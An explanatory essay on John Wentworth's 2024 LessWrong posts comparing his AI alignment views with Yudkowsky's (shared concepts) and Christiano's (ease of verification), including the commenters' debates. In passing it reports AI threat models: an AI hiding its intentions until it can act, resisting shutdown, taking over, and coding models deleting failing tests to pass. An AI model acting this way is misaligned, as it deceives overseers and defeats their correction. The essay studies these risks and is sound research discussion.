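# Wentworth's "AI Model Delta" Posts: Where He Parts from Yudkowsky and Christiano

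## The two posts and the idea of a delta

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them, and researchers disagree widely about how hard it is. In June 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth tried to explain two of these disagreements in short posts on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field argues in public. One post covers his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic than he is, and the other covers his disagreement with Paul Christiano, who is more optimistic. He proposed that most of each disagreement comes from a difference in one belief, which he calls a delta. He and Yudkowsky differ on whether an AI's internal concepts will resemble human ones, while he and Christiano differ on whether people can generally tell good work from bad.

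### The three researchers

Wentworth works on the theory of abstraction, which aims to explain what features of the world a mind will pick out as concepts, and why. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he said he hopes to use such a theory to read an AI's internal concepts reliably, find a good goal among them, and redirect the AI towards it. He gave only about a 10% chance that ordinary training on human feedback, with people fixing problems as they appear, would be enough. Neither of the June posts gives his overall odds of a good outcome, but by the end of 2024 he put them somewhere below 50% and said they had fallen over the year.

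Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is probably the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI, built with anything like present methods, will kill everyone. Wentworth thinks a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable if Yudkowsky's belief about concepts were correct.

Christiano has a doctorate in learning theory, as Filan (2021) mentions in introducing an interview with him. He ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, according to FedScoop. On 16 April 2024, the date given in Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024), the US Commerce Secretary named him the institute's head of AI safety. He counts as an optimist only in this company. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* collects figures he had published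 in 2023: a 22% chance that AI takes over, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI. (The larger figure contains the smaller one, along with war, terrorism and several kinds of unwise decision.)

### Publication

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* came out on 10 June 2024, and *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* followed on 12 June. Each takes about four minutes to read. LessWrong's archive for June 2024 lists the first with 279 points and 107 comments and the second with 196 points and 75 comments, so the discussion is many times longer than the posts.

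LessWrong's editors curated both posts, which means they recommended them to all the site's readers. The editor who chose the first liked it because people usually think of Wentworth and Yudkowsky as roughly in agreement, and few had asked where they differ. The editor who chose the second praised its simplicity and invited someone from the Alignment Research Center to reply. A commenter objected that simplicity is no virtue if the issue is complex and the author has not actually simplified it, and the editor conceded that curating the post might have been a mistake.

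Yudkowsky replied to the post about him, but Christiano did not reply to his. A commenter pointed out that Christiano had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety after joining the government, so his published writing lags behind his current views. When asked whether writing the posts had changed his mind, Wentworth said mostly not, because he had known about both deltas for at least a couple of years.

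### One parameter in a shared program

Wentworth's idea of a delta starts by treating each person's view of the world as something like a program. Learning that today is cloudy sets a "weather" variable to "cloudy", and the program computes what follows. Suppose two people run the same program, except that one parameter is 5 in one copy and 0.3 in the other. Many variables may come out different when the programs run, so the two people will seem to disagree about many things. They could spend years arguing over these one at a time, but it would be more useful to find the parameter that differs.

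A delta is a small, local difference in belief, in one parameter or a few, that accounts for most of two people's other differences when followed through both of their models.

Wentworth offers a second description for readers who know the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In such a model, every variable has a rule that computes it from its causes. The operation do(X = x) replaces the rule for X with the value x and recomputes everything downstream of X. Unlike observing that X equals x, it leaves everything upstream unchanged. For example, someone who sees a wet pavement has some reason to think it rained, while someone who wets the pavement with a hose learns nothing about the rain but can still work out that the pavement will be slippery.

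A delta is one or a few of these operations, enough to make one person's model basically match another's. Wentworth takes his own model, sets the belief about concepts to the value he thinks Yudkowsky gives it, and looks at what changes. As with do(), he does not ask what evidence or habit of reasoning would lead a person to hold that belief. One commenter found this odd, because whatever led the two men to different views about concepts ought to have led them to differ elsewhere. This is a fair worry about real people, whose beliefs are not formed by changing a single variable in isolation.

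### A worked example

The people and numbers here are invented. Ana and Ben both think that a good outcome needs two things. The AI must have concepts close enough to human ones ("shared concepts"), and its builders must then manage to make it pursue the goal they intend ("pointing"). So each of them multiplies:

P(good outcome) = P(shared concepts) × P(pointing succeeds, given shared concepts)

Ana and Ben both give pointing a 50% chance, but Ana thinks shared concepts are 85% likely and Ben thinks they are 5% likely. Cora, who appears later, uses the same formula.

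| | Shared concepts | Pointing | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 85% | 50% | about 43% |
| Ben | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Cora | 85% | 3% | about 2.5% |

Ana's estimate is seventeen times Ben's, and the whole difference comes from the first column. If Ana applies do(shared concepts = 5%) to her own model, she gets exactly Ben's answer. She may also get his answers to questions the table leaves out, such as whether trying to read an AI's internal concepts is worthwhile at all.

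### Deltas, cruxes and the Intellectual Turing Test

LessWrong readers already had the word "crux" for a belief that, if a person changed it, would also change their mind about the larger question in a disagreement. Wentworth says he does not naturally think in cruxes. Unlike a crux, which concerns one person's view of one question, a delta is a difference between two people and covers as many questions as their models can answer.

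Ana puts the chance of a good outcome at 43%, so her answer to whether one is more likely than not is no. Adopting Ben's view of shared concepts would not change that answer, since even certainty about them would raise her figure only to 50%. Shared concepts are therefore not a crux for her on this question, although they are the entire delta between her and Ben. Pointing is a crux for her, because if she became sure it would succeed, her figure would rise to 85% and her answer would change to yes. It is not part of their delta, because she and Ben agree about it.

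Working out a delta also takes only one person, whereas the exercise called double crux requires two people to cooperate, often for a long time, as they look for a single belief that would change both their minds. A reviewer in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* liked deltas for this reason and because the person doing the exercise never has to set aside their own way of thinking.

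To pass an Intellectual Turing Test, a person must set aside their own frame and state an opposing view so well that its holders accept it as theirs. Wentworth says in both posts that he is not attempting this and will keep to his own usual frames. He claims only that changing one setting in his model produces conclusions much like Yudkowsky's or Christiano's. He is a little more cautious about Christiano, whose views his altered model "mostly" reproduces, than about Yudkowsky, whose views it "basically" reproduces.

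A delta can therefore be correct in Wentworth's sense without being the other person's reason for anything. Cora is as gloomy as Ben, but she agrees with Ana about shared concepts and thinks that pointing will almost certainly fail. If Ana knew only Cora's final figure, she could reproduce it by lowering her own estimate of shared concepts, but she would be completely wrong about Cora's reasons. Wentworth's delta could have the same problem, since Yudkowsky guessed in his reply that more of their disagreement was about pointing. Comparing other predictions as well as the final figures would help Ana tell Ben's view from Cora's. Ben should expect attempts to read human concepts off an AI's internals to go badly, but Cora's view gives her no reason to.

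The picture of two nearly identical programs can also fail if the other person's program has no such parameter. One commenter on the first post thought this was true of Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI. In this commenter's view, Wentworth sees the disagreement in terms of the natural abstraction hypothesis (explained below) because it is central to his own thinking, but MIRI doesn't frame its view that way and would put the probability of doom above 90% even if the hypothesis were true. A commenter on the second post raised a milder version of the problem, which is that checking may be easy for some kinds of work and hopeless for others. Wentworth and Christiano could then each be right about some kinds of work, and a single parameter for how easy checking is would hide the variation they ought to be discussing.

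These seem to be serious limits on using deltas to describe other people. They matter less if a delta is a first guess that the other person can correct. Wentworth presents both of his deltas as best guesses, and they are at least specific enough to be easy to reject.

### The beliefs Wentworth varies

In this debate, an ontology is the set of concepts a mind uses to represent the world. Two minds can predict the same events while using different ontologies. For example, a physicist might describe a box of gas by its temperature and volume, while a computer simulation might track the position and velocity of every molecule and have no variable for temperature.

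The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that a wide range of minds, trained or evolved in the same world, arrive at approximately the same concepts, including most of the human ones. Wentworth's standard illustration, which he goes through in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is a box of gas. Each time two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their velocities grows. Every real observer starts with some uncertainty, so after a short while almost everything the observer knew about individual molecules is useless for prediction. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box remain useful. This is as true for a superintelligence as for a human, because the loss of information is a fact about the gas. Temperature is a natural concept in this sense. The hypothesis extends the idea to things like trees and people, which is a large step, and the gas is about as favourable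 a case as anyone could choose.

If the hypothesis holds, people might be able to find their own concepts inside an AI and use them to say what they want. If it fails badly, Wentworth thinks nearly every technical approach to alignment fails too.

Verification is checking whether a piece of work is good, and generation is producing it. A solved sudoku takes a minute to check and may take an hour to produce, and much other work seems similar. Christiano has sometimes summarised his view as "verification is easier than generation". Wentworth suspects that the underlying intuition is the stronger claim that verification is generally easy. The first claim can be true without the second. A client who reads Japanese haltingly and orders a Japanese translation of a contract would find it easier to check the translation than to write it, but may still miss a clause that ruins the deal. The stronger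 claim matters for AI because, if it were true, it would make sense to hand alignment research over to AI systems and have people check the results.

### Wentworth's odds

Wentworth gives his probability that each belief is true, not the probability that Yudkowsky or Christiano holds it.

Wentworth puts about 10–20% on Yudkowsky being basically right that AIs will have alien concepts, and adds that this is not his median expectation. With a 99% chance of doom in such a world, this possibility adds roughly 10 to 20 percentage points to his overall estimate of disaster. By the end of the year, that overall estimate was above 50%. Unless he had come to think Yudkowsky much more likely to be right about alien concepts, most of his pessimism must come from worlds where Yudkowsky is wrong about them and disaster happens anyway.

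Wentworth gives "approximately-zero" probability to Christiano's view that verification is generally easy, and calls him "completely out to lunch" on the point. A commenter objected that the post on Christiano offers nowhere near enough evidence for so strong a claim. Wentworth answered that the post was not meant to convince people of it. That is honest, but it leaves readers with only his word for the number. The claim is also narrower than it sounds, because he still gives a significant probability to people successfully handing most alignment work to AI, though he would not expect this to work in most cases. The two men had seemed closer before. In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth wrote that he, Christiano and the researcher Scott Garrabrant had all converged on roughly the same theoretical problem.

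## The delta with Yudkowsky: whether AI will share human concepts

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists 43 reasons to expect that building very capable AI will kill everyone. In item 33 he writes that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use, and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example was GPT-3, an early language model. He thought that even someone who could see past the numbers inside it would very likely find little that made sense in human terms.

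Wentworth quotes this item in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* and reads it as rejecting the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for the concepts that matter. That reading is reasonable, but the item is also the last in a group about interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network is doing from its internals. Several nearby items concern people's inability to read or check an AI's thoughts, and those thoughts could be very hard to read even if the AI's concept of a tree were much like ours.

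### The doom argument

Wentworth starts by assuming that people will build superhuman agents that pursue goals, since plenty of researchers openly say they are trying to. He also assumes these agents will be so much more powerful than humanity that people will have almost no bargaining power, and everything will depend on the agents' goals.

Suppose human concepts have no faithful and robust translation into the AI's ontology, where "robust" means that the translation works in strange cases as well as everyday ones. Then nobody can give the AI human values, because those values are made of human concepts. Nobody can get it to follow instructions either, because nothing in its ontology reliably matches the words. Corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, is also a human concept, so it has the same problem. But it might be an exception. Wentworth describes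 one of Yudkowsky's hopes as being that corrigibility is so natural a concept that it translates even into a very alien ontology.

A more modest aim would be an AI that wants to keep humans around. It would preserve whatever fit its own nearest category to "human", and would replace people with something in that category that used fewer resources. One commenter was less sure that this would be so bad, because an alien mind's ideal human might still be human in the ways that matter, as an uploaded mind might be. In Wentworth's argument, interpretability has the same problem. Researchers could find rough correlations between an AI's internals and human concepts, but these would break down in new situations, even with better tools.

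The problem may not show at first, because a mistranslated goal and the intended one can agree in every situation anyone has examined. But a strong optimiser searches widely for whatever scores highest on its actual goal, and the highest-scoring options are often strange ones where the two goals have no particular reason to agree. Once an agent optimises hard enough, the translation fails and people die. Wentworth expects more powerful AIs to have more alien ontologies, so waiting doesn't help. A smart AI would also foresee the divergence and have a reason to hide its intentions until it could act on them.

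Wentworth says that he oversimplified at the translation step. In such a world, he would actually expect a translation to exist but to be very long in the AI's internal language, so that people would need very high precision to instil it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that specifying "human" in that language takes 1,000 bits and that training settles 980 of them. The remaining 20 bits leave about a million versions of the concept, all consistent with everything training has checked. If the AI already had a concept close to the human one, its builders would only need to indicate which of its concepts they meant, and picking one out of a million takes about 20 bits in total. This is only a rough picture, because real training favours some versions over others, but it explains how a goal can take few bits to specify in one ontology and impractically many in another.

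### If the concepts do translate

If the belief is set back to Wentworth's own value, most human concepts have a reasonably short translation and all of these approaches become possible again. They might still fail, because an AI can have an accurate concept of honesty without tending to be honest.

Wentworth's own plan is to find a good goal among an AI's concepts and redirect the AI towards it. In *The Plan*, he calls the last step "retarget the search". It assumes that the AI contains a general search procedure, which takes in a goal and looks for ways to reach it. If engineers could find where the goal is stored, they could put the chosen concept there directly instead of trying to instil it through rewards. Wentworth offers this as one fairly clear example of how engineers might point an AI at a concept, but he doesn't commit to it because he expects about one more change as large as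 the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) before the systems he worries about most.

One commenter, whose views are close to Yudkowsky's, doubts that the search procedure will exist. The commenter expects the default to be a mess of patched-together optimising routines with no single place for a goal. Even with the right concepts, someone would still have to combine them into descriptions of whole states of the world before they could serve as a goal.

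Another commenter, replying to *The Plan*, objects to the choice of target. Love and humour may be natural concepts for humans because of how human minds work, but much less natural for an AI. Copying them into an AI would also leave out how people revise their values as they learn and reflect. The builders would need a more indirect target, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. The commenter sees little reason to expect an AI to have that concept unless someone teaches it.

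### An AI that thinks in quantum fields

The commenter ozziegooen argued to Wentworth at length that it is hard to see how an AI could outwit humanity without understanding people. Language models can already discuss human affairs. Physicists who know relativity can still answer a school mechanics question in Newton's terms, so a superhuman AI ought to be able to work in human terms when it needs to.

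Wentworth answered with a toy example, an AI that models the world directly as quantum fields. It simulates everything people consist of, but it doesn't reason using concepts like "person" or "promise". It can still hold a conversation by simulating what would follow from each sound its speaker could make and choosing the ones that lead to its goal. It could pass an exam by predicting which answers the grader would mark correct, without considering what the questions mean. To instruct it in its own terms, someone would have to specify the instruction at the level of quantum fields.

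Wentworth doesn't expect anyone to build this machine. He said he was playing devil's advocate and that his median expectation agreed with ozziegooen's. The example shows that skill in dealing with people doesn't logically require human concepts, but it is much weaker evidence of what training will produce. Another commenter argued that a system learning from huge amounts of English is under strong pressure to develop a solid mapping between its internals and English, and reasoning in terms of ideas like "belief" and "intention" also takes far less computation than reasoning in terms of particles.

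A commenter named Keith raised a different difficulty. An AI that shared no human concepts could not understand human science either, so it would have to rediscover physics through slow experiments, and people might have decades to unplug it. An AI that shared enough of the human ontology to use our textbooks would probably share enough to understand our values. The quantum-field AI avoids this problem only because Wentworth has it start with a complete physics. Keith's argument works against a total failure of translation, but much less well against a partial one, in which an AI shares our concepts of chemistry but not our concepts of ethics.

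Ozziegooen then asked why it matters whether an AI uses human concepts if it can act just as well without them, and suggested that people could ask it to improve a company in a way they would accept after long deliberation. Wentworth replied that the AI acts well by the standard of its own goal, which is expressed in its own ontology. Its notions of "the company" and of people "accepting" the result may match ours in familiar cases but differ elsewhere.

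An AI can predict how people would judge an outcome without having a goal defined by their judgments. Another commenter pointed out that an AI will learn to predict people's judgments because doing so is useful for almost anything, including manipulation, whereas someone has to give it the goal. Likewise, an adult can understand a four-year-old's theory that governments do bad things because they contain evil people, and see why the child wants to replace them with good people, without adopting any of it. This commenter rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis but still expects powerful AIs to understand people very well. Ironically, as the commenter admits, this view also implies that AIs will converge on similar concepts to one another, which give a more accurate picture of the world than ours do.

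The gap between prediction and goal matters most when nobody is present to judge. Suppose training rewards the quantum-field AI whenever its outputs match a philosopher's verdicts. The AI could score well by modelling the philosopher's moral views, or by predicting the sound waves in one region of air in the philosopher's room. Both methods give the same answers while the philosopher is there talking. After the philosopher leaves, the sound-wave method still produces answers, but they have nothing to do with ethics.

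A sceptic in the thread replied that engineers already hold back some of their data to test for failures like this, and that a company would have a strong financial reason to fix them. But held-back data usually comes from the same source as the training data, so the philosopher is present in all of it, and the trouble comes from judgments that nobody ever makes. This seems a good answer, but it doesn't depend much on alien concepts, because an AI with ordinary concepts could also learn what the philosopher said instead of what the philosopher believed.

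An AI that can simulate anyone could also simulate a wise philosopher and ask for advice, as the sceptic suggested. Making it do so would be hard, because someone would have to locate the philosopher in the simulated fields and tie the AI's goal to the answer. Wentworth's example is meant to illustrate alien concepts, but the difficulty is again how to point the AI at the right thing.

### Yudkowsky's reply

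Yudkowsky replied the day after the post appeared. He expects noticeable overlap with human concepts where an AI is just predicting the natural world, and he wouldn't be surprised if it had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less overlap in concepts that concern actions and what can be done with things. He thinks the largest differences will be in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the inner workings of the mind that uses them.

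His example is "easy to understand". Whether a proof is easy to understand depends partly on human brains, for which thinking takes effort. Most people, he said, miss this dependence on their own minds and treat the concept's boundary as a feature of the world. An AI with nothing like effort might lack the concept. It might sort problems by how readily seven different kinds of method solve them, or only into those it can predict and those it can't. He allowed that the human concept might still map onto the AI's concepts, because it is fairly general.

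In Yudkowsky's view, corrigibility and human values are both heavily reflective, so the overlap he grants between AI and human concepts mostly doesn't cover them. One commenter defended the claim that human values are reflective by noting that much of what people want concerns their own experiences, such as being happy or free of pain, and that they also want some control over their own futures. A robot that only tries to reduce the amount of blue in the universe needs almost no such concepts.

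Other commenters replied that people are part of the world an AI has to predict. They argued that a good model of human behaviour would probably contain fairly explicit variables for what people value, and perhaps for what they would come to value after more thought. One commenter compared this to predicting students' mistakes in mathematics, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. This seems a strong objection to the idea that an AI would lack the concepts altogether, since an AI could learn a concept that is reflective for us as an ordinary fact about humans. But the objection leaves open whether the AI's own goals would have anything to do with that concept.

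Yudkowsky then raised what he called an entirely separate concern. He doubts that machine learning can robustly point an AI in any direction its builders intend, even if there is a reasonably short mapping from that direction to the AI's ontology. "My guess is that more of the disagreement lies here," he wrote.

On this account Yudkowsky is closer to Cora than to Ben in the previous section's example, and Wentworth's delta explains at most part of the disagreement. A commenter noted that the reply is much milder than item 33 of *AGI Ruin*. This may not be a change of mind, since Yudkowsky had presented *AGI Ruin* as something of a rant and has said he isn't particularly happy with it. Another commenter, who used to work at MIRI, remembered him as the more optimistic of the two about keeping a concept like the carbon atoms in a diamond stable while an AI's understanding of physics improved.

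### Wentworth's two answers

Wentworth immediately answered that he doubted much of their disagreement was about pointing, because he doesn't expect current training methods to point an AI robustly either. He mostly places his hopes in other approaches. He does think pointing explains his differences with several more optimistic researchers.

Wentworth and Yudkowsky could agree about training and still disagree about whether any other method will work. Retargeting the search is only possible if researchers can find and read the concept they want, so a person's view of an AI's concepts partly determines whether they think it can be pointed at one. Wentworth's delta therefore holds only in part, because Yudkowsky stated his doubt for the case where a usable mapping exists.

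A year and a half later, for LessWrong's review of posts from 2024, Wentworth wrote a longer answer. He found it obvious that an AI would not use "easy to understand" internally the way a human does, and at first couldn't see why that would matter. He guessed that Yudkowsky is used to correcting people who imagine AIs as human. Like the commenters, he thought "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept for any mind that predicts humans, although he wasn't confident. If so, people could still use such concepts in alignment, as long as they didn't expect the AI to care about those concepts on its own.

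He also questioned how many reflective concepts the work requires. The first things he would want from a strong AI are in hard science and engineering, such as running uploaded human minds, and he usually doesn't imagine giving it instructions in ordinary language. This would shrink the translation problem considerably but not remove it, because an AI designing hardware still needs something to stop it from doing harm along the way, and corrigibility is the usual candidate.

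Here Wentworth reported a new difference that had developed since the exchange: he now thinks corrigibility may not be a reflective concept. Yudkowsky picks it out indirectly. He imagines an AI that is building another AI, knows it may make mistakes, and asks how it would want the new one to behave. That description depends heavily on the inner workings of a mind, but the behaviour it picks out need not. ("The number Ana is thinking of" depends on Ana's mind, although the number may just be 7.)

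Wentworth suspects that corrigible behaviour is close to what comes with an instrumental goal, one held only as a step towards something else. For example, someone fetching eggs for a cook's cake has reason not to wreck the kitchen on the way, and to stop if the cook changes the menu. If corrigibility has a simple core, he thinks this may be it.

Yudkowsky raises a different objection to corrigibility in *AGI Ruin*. An agent cannot fetch the coffee if it has been shut down, so almost any goal gives it a reason to resist shutdown. MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would allow itself to be shut down. Even if Wentworth is right that corrigibility is a simple concept, it could still be very hard to make an AI corrigible.

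### Pessimism without alien concepts

The commenter who thought MIRI would stay just as gloomy if the natural abstraction hypothesis were true explained why by dividing a mind into two parts, its model of the world and everything else, including its planning, its habits of thought and whatever it uses as goals. In the commenter's view, MIRI mainly claims that the second part will be alien. Researchers might find the concept of human flourishing inside an AI and still have no idea whether a given process was planning to promote it, looking something up, or doing nothing with it. The commenter also doubted that anyone would solve natural abstraction before the AI companies built something fatal by trial and error.

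The rest of *AGI Ruin* supports this reading. In item 16 Yudkowsky argues that training hard on an exact objective doesn't produce a system that pursues that objective in new circumstances. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. He considers this enough by itself to defeat whole categories of alignment proposals, and the argument doesn't depend on AI having alien concepts. In item 21 he argues that reality corrects false beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions, but doesn't correct a goal that merely happened to fit the training cases. He even writes there that the question of what the environment is really like has something like a single answer, which is quite compatible with AI and humans sharing much of their ontology.

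In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how dangerous alien motives would be if AIs had them. He was responding to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that present methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives, that the world such AIs most want is worthless to humans, and that superintelligent ones will be able to bring it about.

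Carlsmith has some doubts that AI motives will be strange. Language models learn from human writing, so they probably have concepts like honesty early in training, before developers do most of the work of shaping their motives. Evolution could not aim humans at genetic fitness in this way, because early humans had no concept of it. Still, he finds strange motives plausible, and he grants for the sake of argument that even slightly wrong long-term goals lead to terrible outcomes if an AI optimises for them hard enough.

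Carlsmith thinks people should instead build an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. It would refuse by ruling out certain actions, which tolerates more error. He compares recognising pictures of cats with producing the most cat-like picture possible. A slightly odd concept of a cat is good enough to recognise nearly all cats, but searching for its most extreme example may produce something bizarre. He also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some unusual cases. This AI is safe if the two concepts also agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

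This bears on the step in Wentworth's argument where strong optimisation exposes the mistranslation. If an AI uses a concept only to rule out actions, optimisation puts less pressure on small errors in the concept, though it still puts some. Carlsmith accepts that an AI pursuing a long-term goal may find a harmful route that its prohibitions don't cover, and that a prohibition on lying may stop working if the AI's ontology changes. He also says that alien motives make behaviour harder to predict, and that relying on them in AIs smarter than humans would be extremely dangerous. His case is persuasive against the claim that doom is nearly certain, and he doesn't claim much more for it.

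In 2026 a LessWrong writer reviewed *AGI Ruin* and came away with a lower opinion of it, though they still agreed with most of its items. The writer noted that current AI agents accept changed instructions mid-task without resisting. A commenter answered that these systems aren't yet coherent enough for this to be strong evidence. Another said that no publicly known training method gives good reason to believe an AI's preferences concern the world itself rather than just the signals it receives. Someone else replied that earlier coding models deleted failing tests to get a passing result more often than current ones do, which suggests that training can shift preferences at least partway towards the real outcome.

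The reviewer's main complaint was that Yudkowsky's argument relies mostly on phrases like "far out-of-distribution" and "sufficiently powerful" without specifying how far or how powerful. Wentworth's version has the same weakness. In it, the translation fails once an agent applies enough optimisation pressure, but he gives no way to tell how much is enough.

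## The delta with Christiano: whether work is easy to check

Wentworth's disagreement with Christiano is mostly about how well people can judge work they didn't do themselves, whereas his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about what goes on inside an AI. The debate with Christiano conflates three claims.

"Work is easy to check" can mean that checking is easier than producing, that checking is easy in absolute terms, or, most strongly, that people can check every property safety depends on well enough to rely on the answer. The strongest claim can be false even when most properties are easy to check. Someone buying a house, for example, can try the taps, the windows and most other things in an afternoon and still know nothing about the foundations.

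*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* attributes to Christiano, roughly, the absolute claim that work is easy to check. When Wentworth adopts that claim, he gets a world in which delegation basically works, because people can tell whether the work they delegated was done properly. Several of the consequences he draws are not about AI.

### Household goods and an air conditioner

Wentworth expects most of the things in his house, such as his keyboard, desk, sink and refrigerator, to be bad in ways he hasn't noticed. He thinks that if he researched one in depth, he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would happily have paid to avoid. But a flaw that buyers don't notice doesn't affect what they buy, so the manufacturer has little reason to fix it. One of his examples is a desk and screen that hold his neck at a slightly awkward angle. He adjusts without thinking,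 and when his neck hurts later it takes some work to find out why.

Commenters pointed out that anyone can tell whether a water bottle leaks or a pepper grinder grinds pepper without knowing how to make either. Wentworth agreed, but said that the properties people can easily check usually don't include all the ones they care about. Another commenter said that when they learned more about popular products, they mostly discovered clever features they hadn't appreciated. They added that anyone with enough time could find some way to improve anything, so what matters is how much effort it takes.

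Wentworth and Christiano had already argued at length about a portable air conditioner. Wentworth wrote about it in 2022, when it was the top-rated new one on Amazon, with an average of 4.7 stars. Its single hose blew hot air out of the window, so outdoor air, also hot on a hot day, had to leak into the house to replace it. A second hose would avoid this by bringing in outdoor air to carry the heat away. Customers felt cold air near the machine and were satisfied, and Wentworth saw no reviews that mentioned the hot air coming in elsewhere.

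Christiano replied that the missing hose reduced the machine's efficiency by perhaps 25–30%, that people mostly want to cool the room they are in, and that the US Department of Energy's rating probably accounted for the leak. Wentworth looked into the rating and found that 80% of its weight went to a test in which the outdoor air was only 3°F warmer than the indoor air.

Wentworth then attached a second hose, made of cardboard, to his air conditioner and hung thermometers around the room, as he describes in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022). He had predicted that the gap between outdoor and indoor temperatures would be at least 50% larger with two hoses, with 100% as his middle estimate. Christiano had predicted 33–43%. The gap was 10% larger with the fan on low and 19% larger with it on high, less than either had predicted.

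However, the room was 13°F cooler than outside even with the machine off, probably because the neighbouring rooms kept it cool. Wentworth therefore used the room's machine-off temperature as his baseline. By that measure, one hose had cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, about twice as much. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis, since he hadn't committed to it in advance. He had also run the machine-off test in the evening, when it was several degrees cooler outside. If he had instead subtracted the machine-off gap between indoors and outdoors, two hoses would have appeared to cool the room about 1.6 times as much as one.

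Wentworth still concluded that flaws like this are common, because a second hose adds at most $20 to a machine that costs $300–500. He admitted he was slightly worried that he was avoiding evidence against his view. A commenter who had built consumer products objected that engineers work within limits on price and packaging that outsiders don't see. The commenter added that shops already sell two-hose models to people who want them, and that the single-hose machine had cooled the room to about 66°F, already slightly below the usual comfortable range.

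Two very capable people needed weeks of argument, and tests with a dozen thermometers and a cardboard tube, to settle roughly how much an air conditioner's missing hose matters. This is decent evidence that checking isn't easy. It doesn't count against the claim that checking is easier than doing the work, though, because designing a good air conditioner would have taken them much longer.

### Organisations, HCH and sudden progress

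Wentworth summarises his view of large organisations as "don't". He thinks they are deeply dysfunctional almost everywhere, and guesses that Christiano thinks most of them serve their customers reasonably well.

He sees the same difference in their attitudes to HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an idealised model of delegation that Christiano developed. Suppose someone asks whether a city should build a tram line. The person at the top does a little work on the question, asks assistants what the line would cost and who would ride it, and combines their answers. Each assistant does the same with smaller questions, until the questions are simple enough to answer at once. Each assistant is a copy of the whole process, so HCH's answer is whatever the person would say if they could consult HCH on any part of the question.

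A made-up example shows how much checking matters in HCH. If everyone asks three questions and the tree goes five levels below the top, it contains 364 people. Suppose each person makes a serious mistake 1% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the final answer. Without checking, the final answer is sound less than 3% of the time. If checking catches nine out of ten mistakes, that rises to about 69%. Wentworth expects people to miss the mistakes that matter, and says his main response to HCH is to "run away screaming".

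One commenter objected that HCH is a definition for thought experiments, and that a single AI could imitate its answers without any tree of assistants. Another complained that the model was eight years old and that Wentworth should have addressed the Alignment Research Center's newer work or experiments in which AIs debate each other.

Wentworth also blames poor checking for most of the inefficiency in the world's markets. If users can't tell when the software they depend on is bad, plenty of easy improvements remain. So he expects AI software to become several orders of magnitude more efficient soon after AIs can develop numerical algorithms better than humans, which would make AI progress relatively abrupt. Christiano expects smoother progress, which makes sense if users notice bad software and the easy improvements are mostly gone. A commenter thought Wentworth's prediction depended more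 on how far the first such AIs surpass people than on how hard their work is to check.

### The argument from NP

People who think checking is easier than producing often appeal to computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Checking a finished colouring takes one look at each border, but finding one may take an enormous search. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly, although nobody has proved it.

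Wentworth replies that NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the comparison shows only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. He thinks most real problems are outside NP, and gives the example of choosing the best refrigerator by his long-term values. To put this in NP, he would have to write a formula that was true only for the right refrigerator, and he has no idea how. Even a perfect simulation of himself wouldn't help, because his long-term values differ from both what he says he wants and what he chooses. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that one refrigerator was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were correct.

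A commenter objected that choosing a refrigerator isn't a formal problem, so it makes little sense to ask which complexity class it belongs to. Counting all the ways to make a logical formula true is a formal problem that is probably outside NP, but it can still be solved slowly by trying every combination. Nobody can describe even a slow method for choosing the refrigerator. If Wentworth could write down a function that scored refrigerators by his values, he would only have to score them all and pick the one with the highest score.

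This objection seems right, and it weakens both sides' use of NP. Complexity theory gives little reason to think that real work is easy to check, but a refrigerator is hard to check because the buyer doesn't fully know what to check for, not because it falls outside NP.

In a 2022 exchange with Wentworth, Christiano said that most people's intuitions about checking come from everyday experience instead. Wentworth thought everyday experience was selective in the same way, because people mostly outsource jobs whose results they can judge.

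### Christiano's own words

Christiano didn't answer the 2024 post, so his earlier writing is the best guide to whether it describes him correctly. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he made the relative claim, writing that in research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". When asked for examples, he said he thought this was true essentially all the time, though he had worked in only a few fields.

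He and Wentworth had argued about alignment research in particular earlier that year. Wentworth asked readers to imagine every possible ten-page document and pick out those that a human judge would consider good alignment proposals. Wentworth argued that only an exponentially small fraction of these would actually be good, because being good is a further complicated condition on top of looking good. Another commenter gave an example in which 2^200 documents look promising and 2^100 of those are correct, so a promising document picked at random has one chance in 2^100 of being correct.

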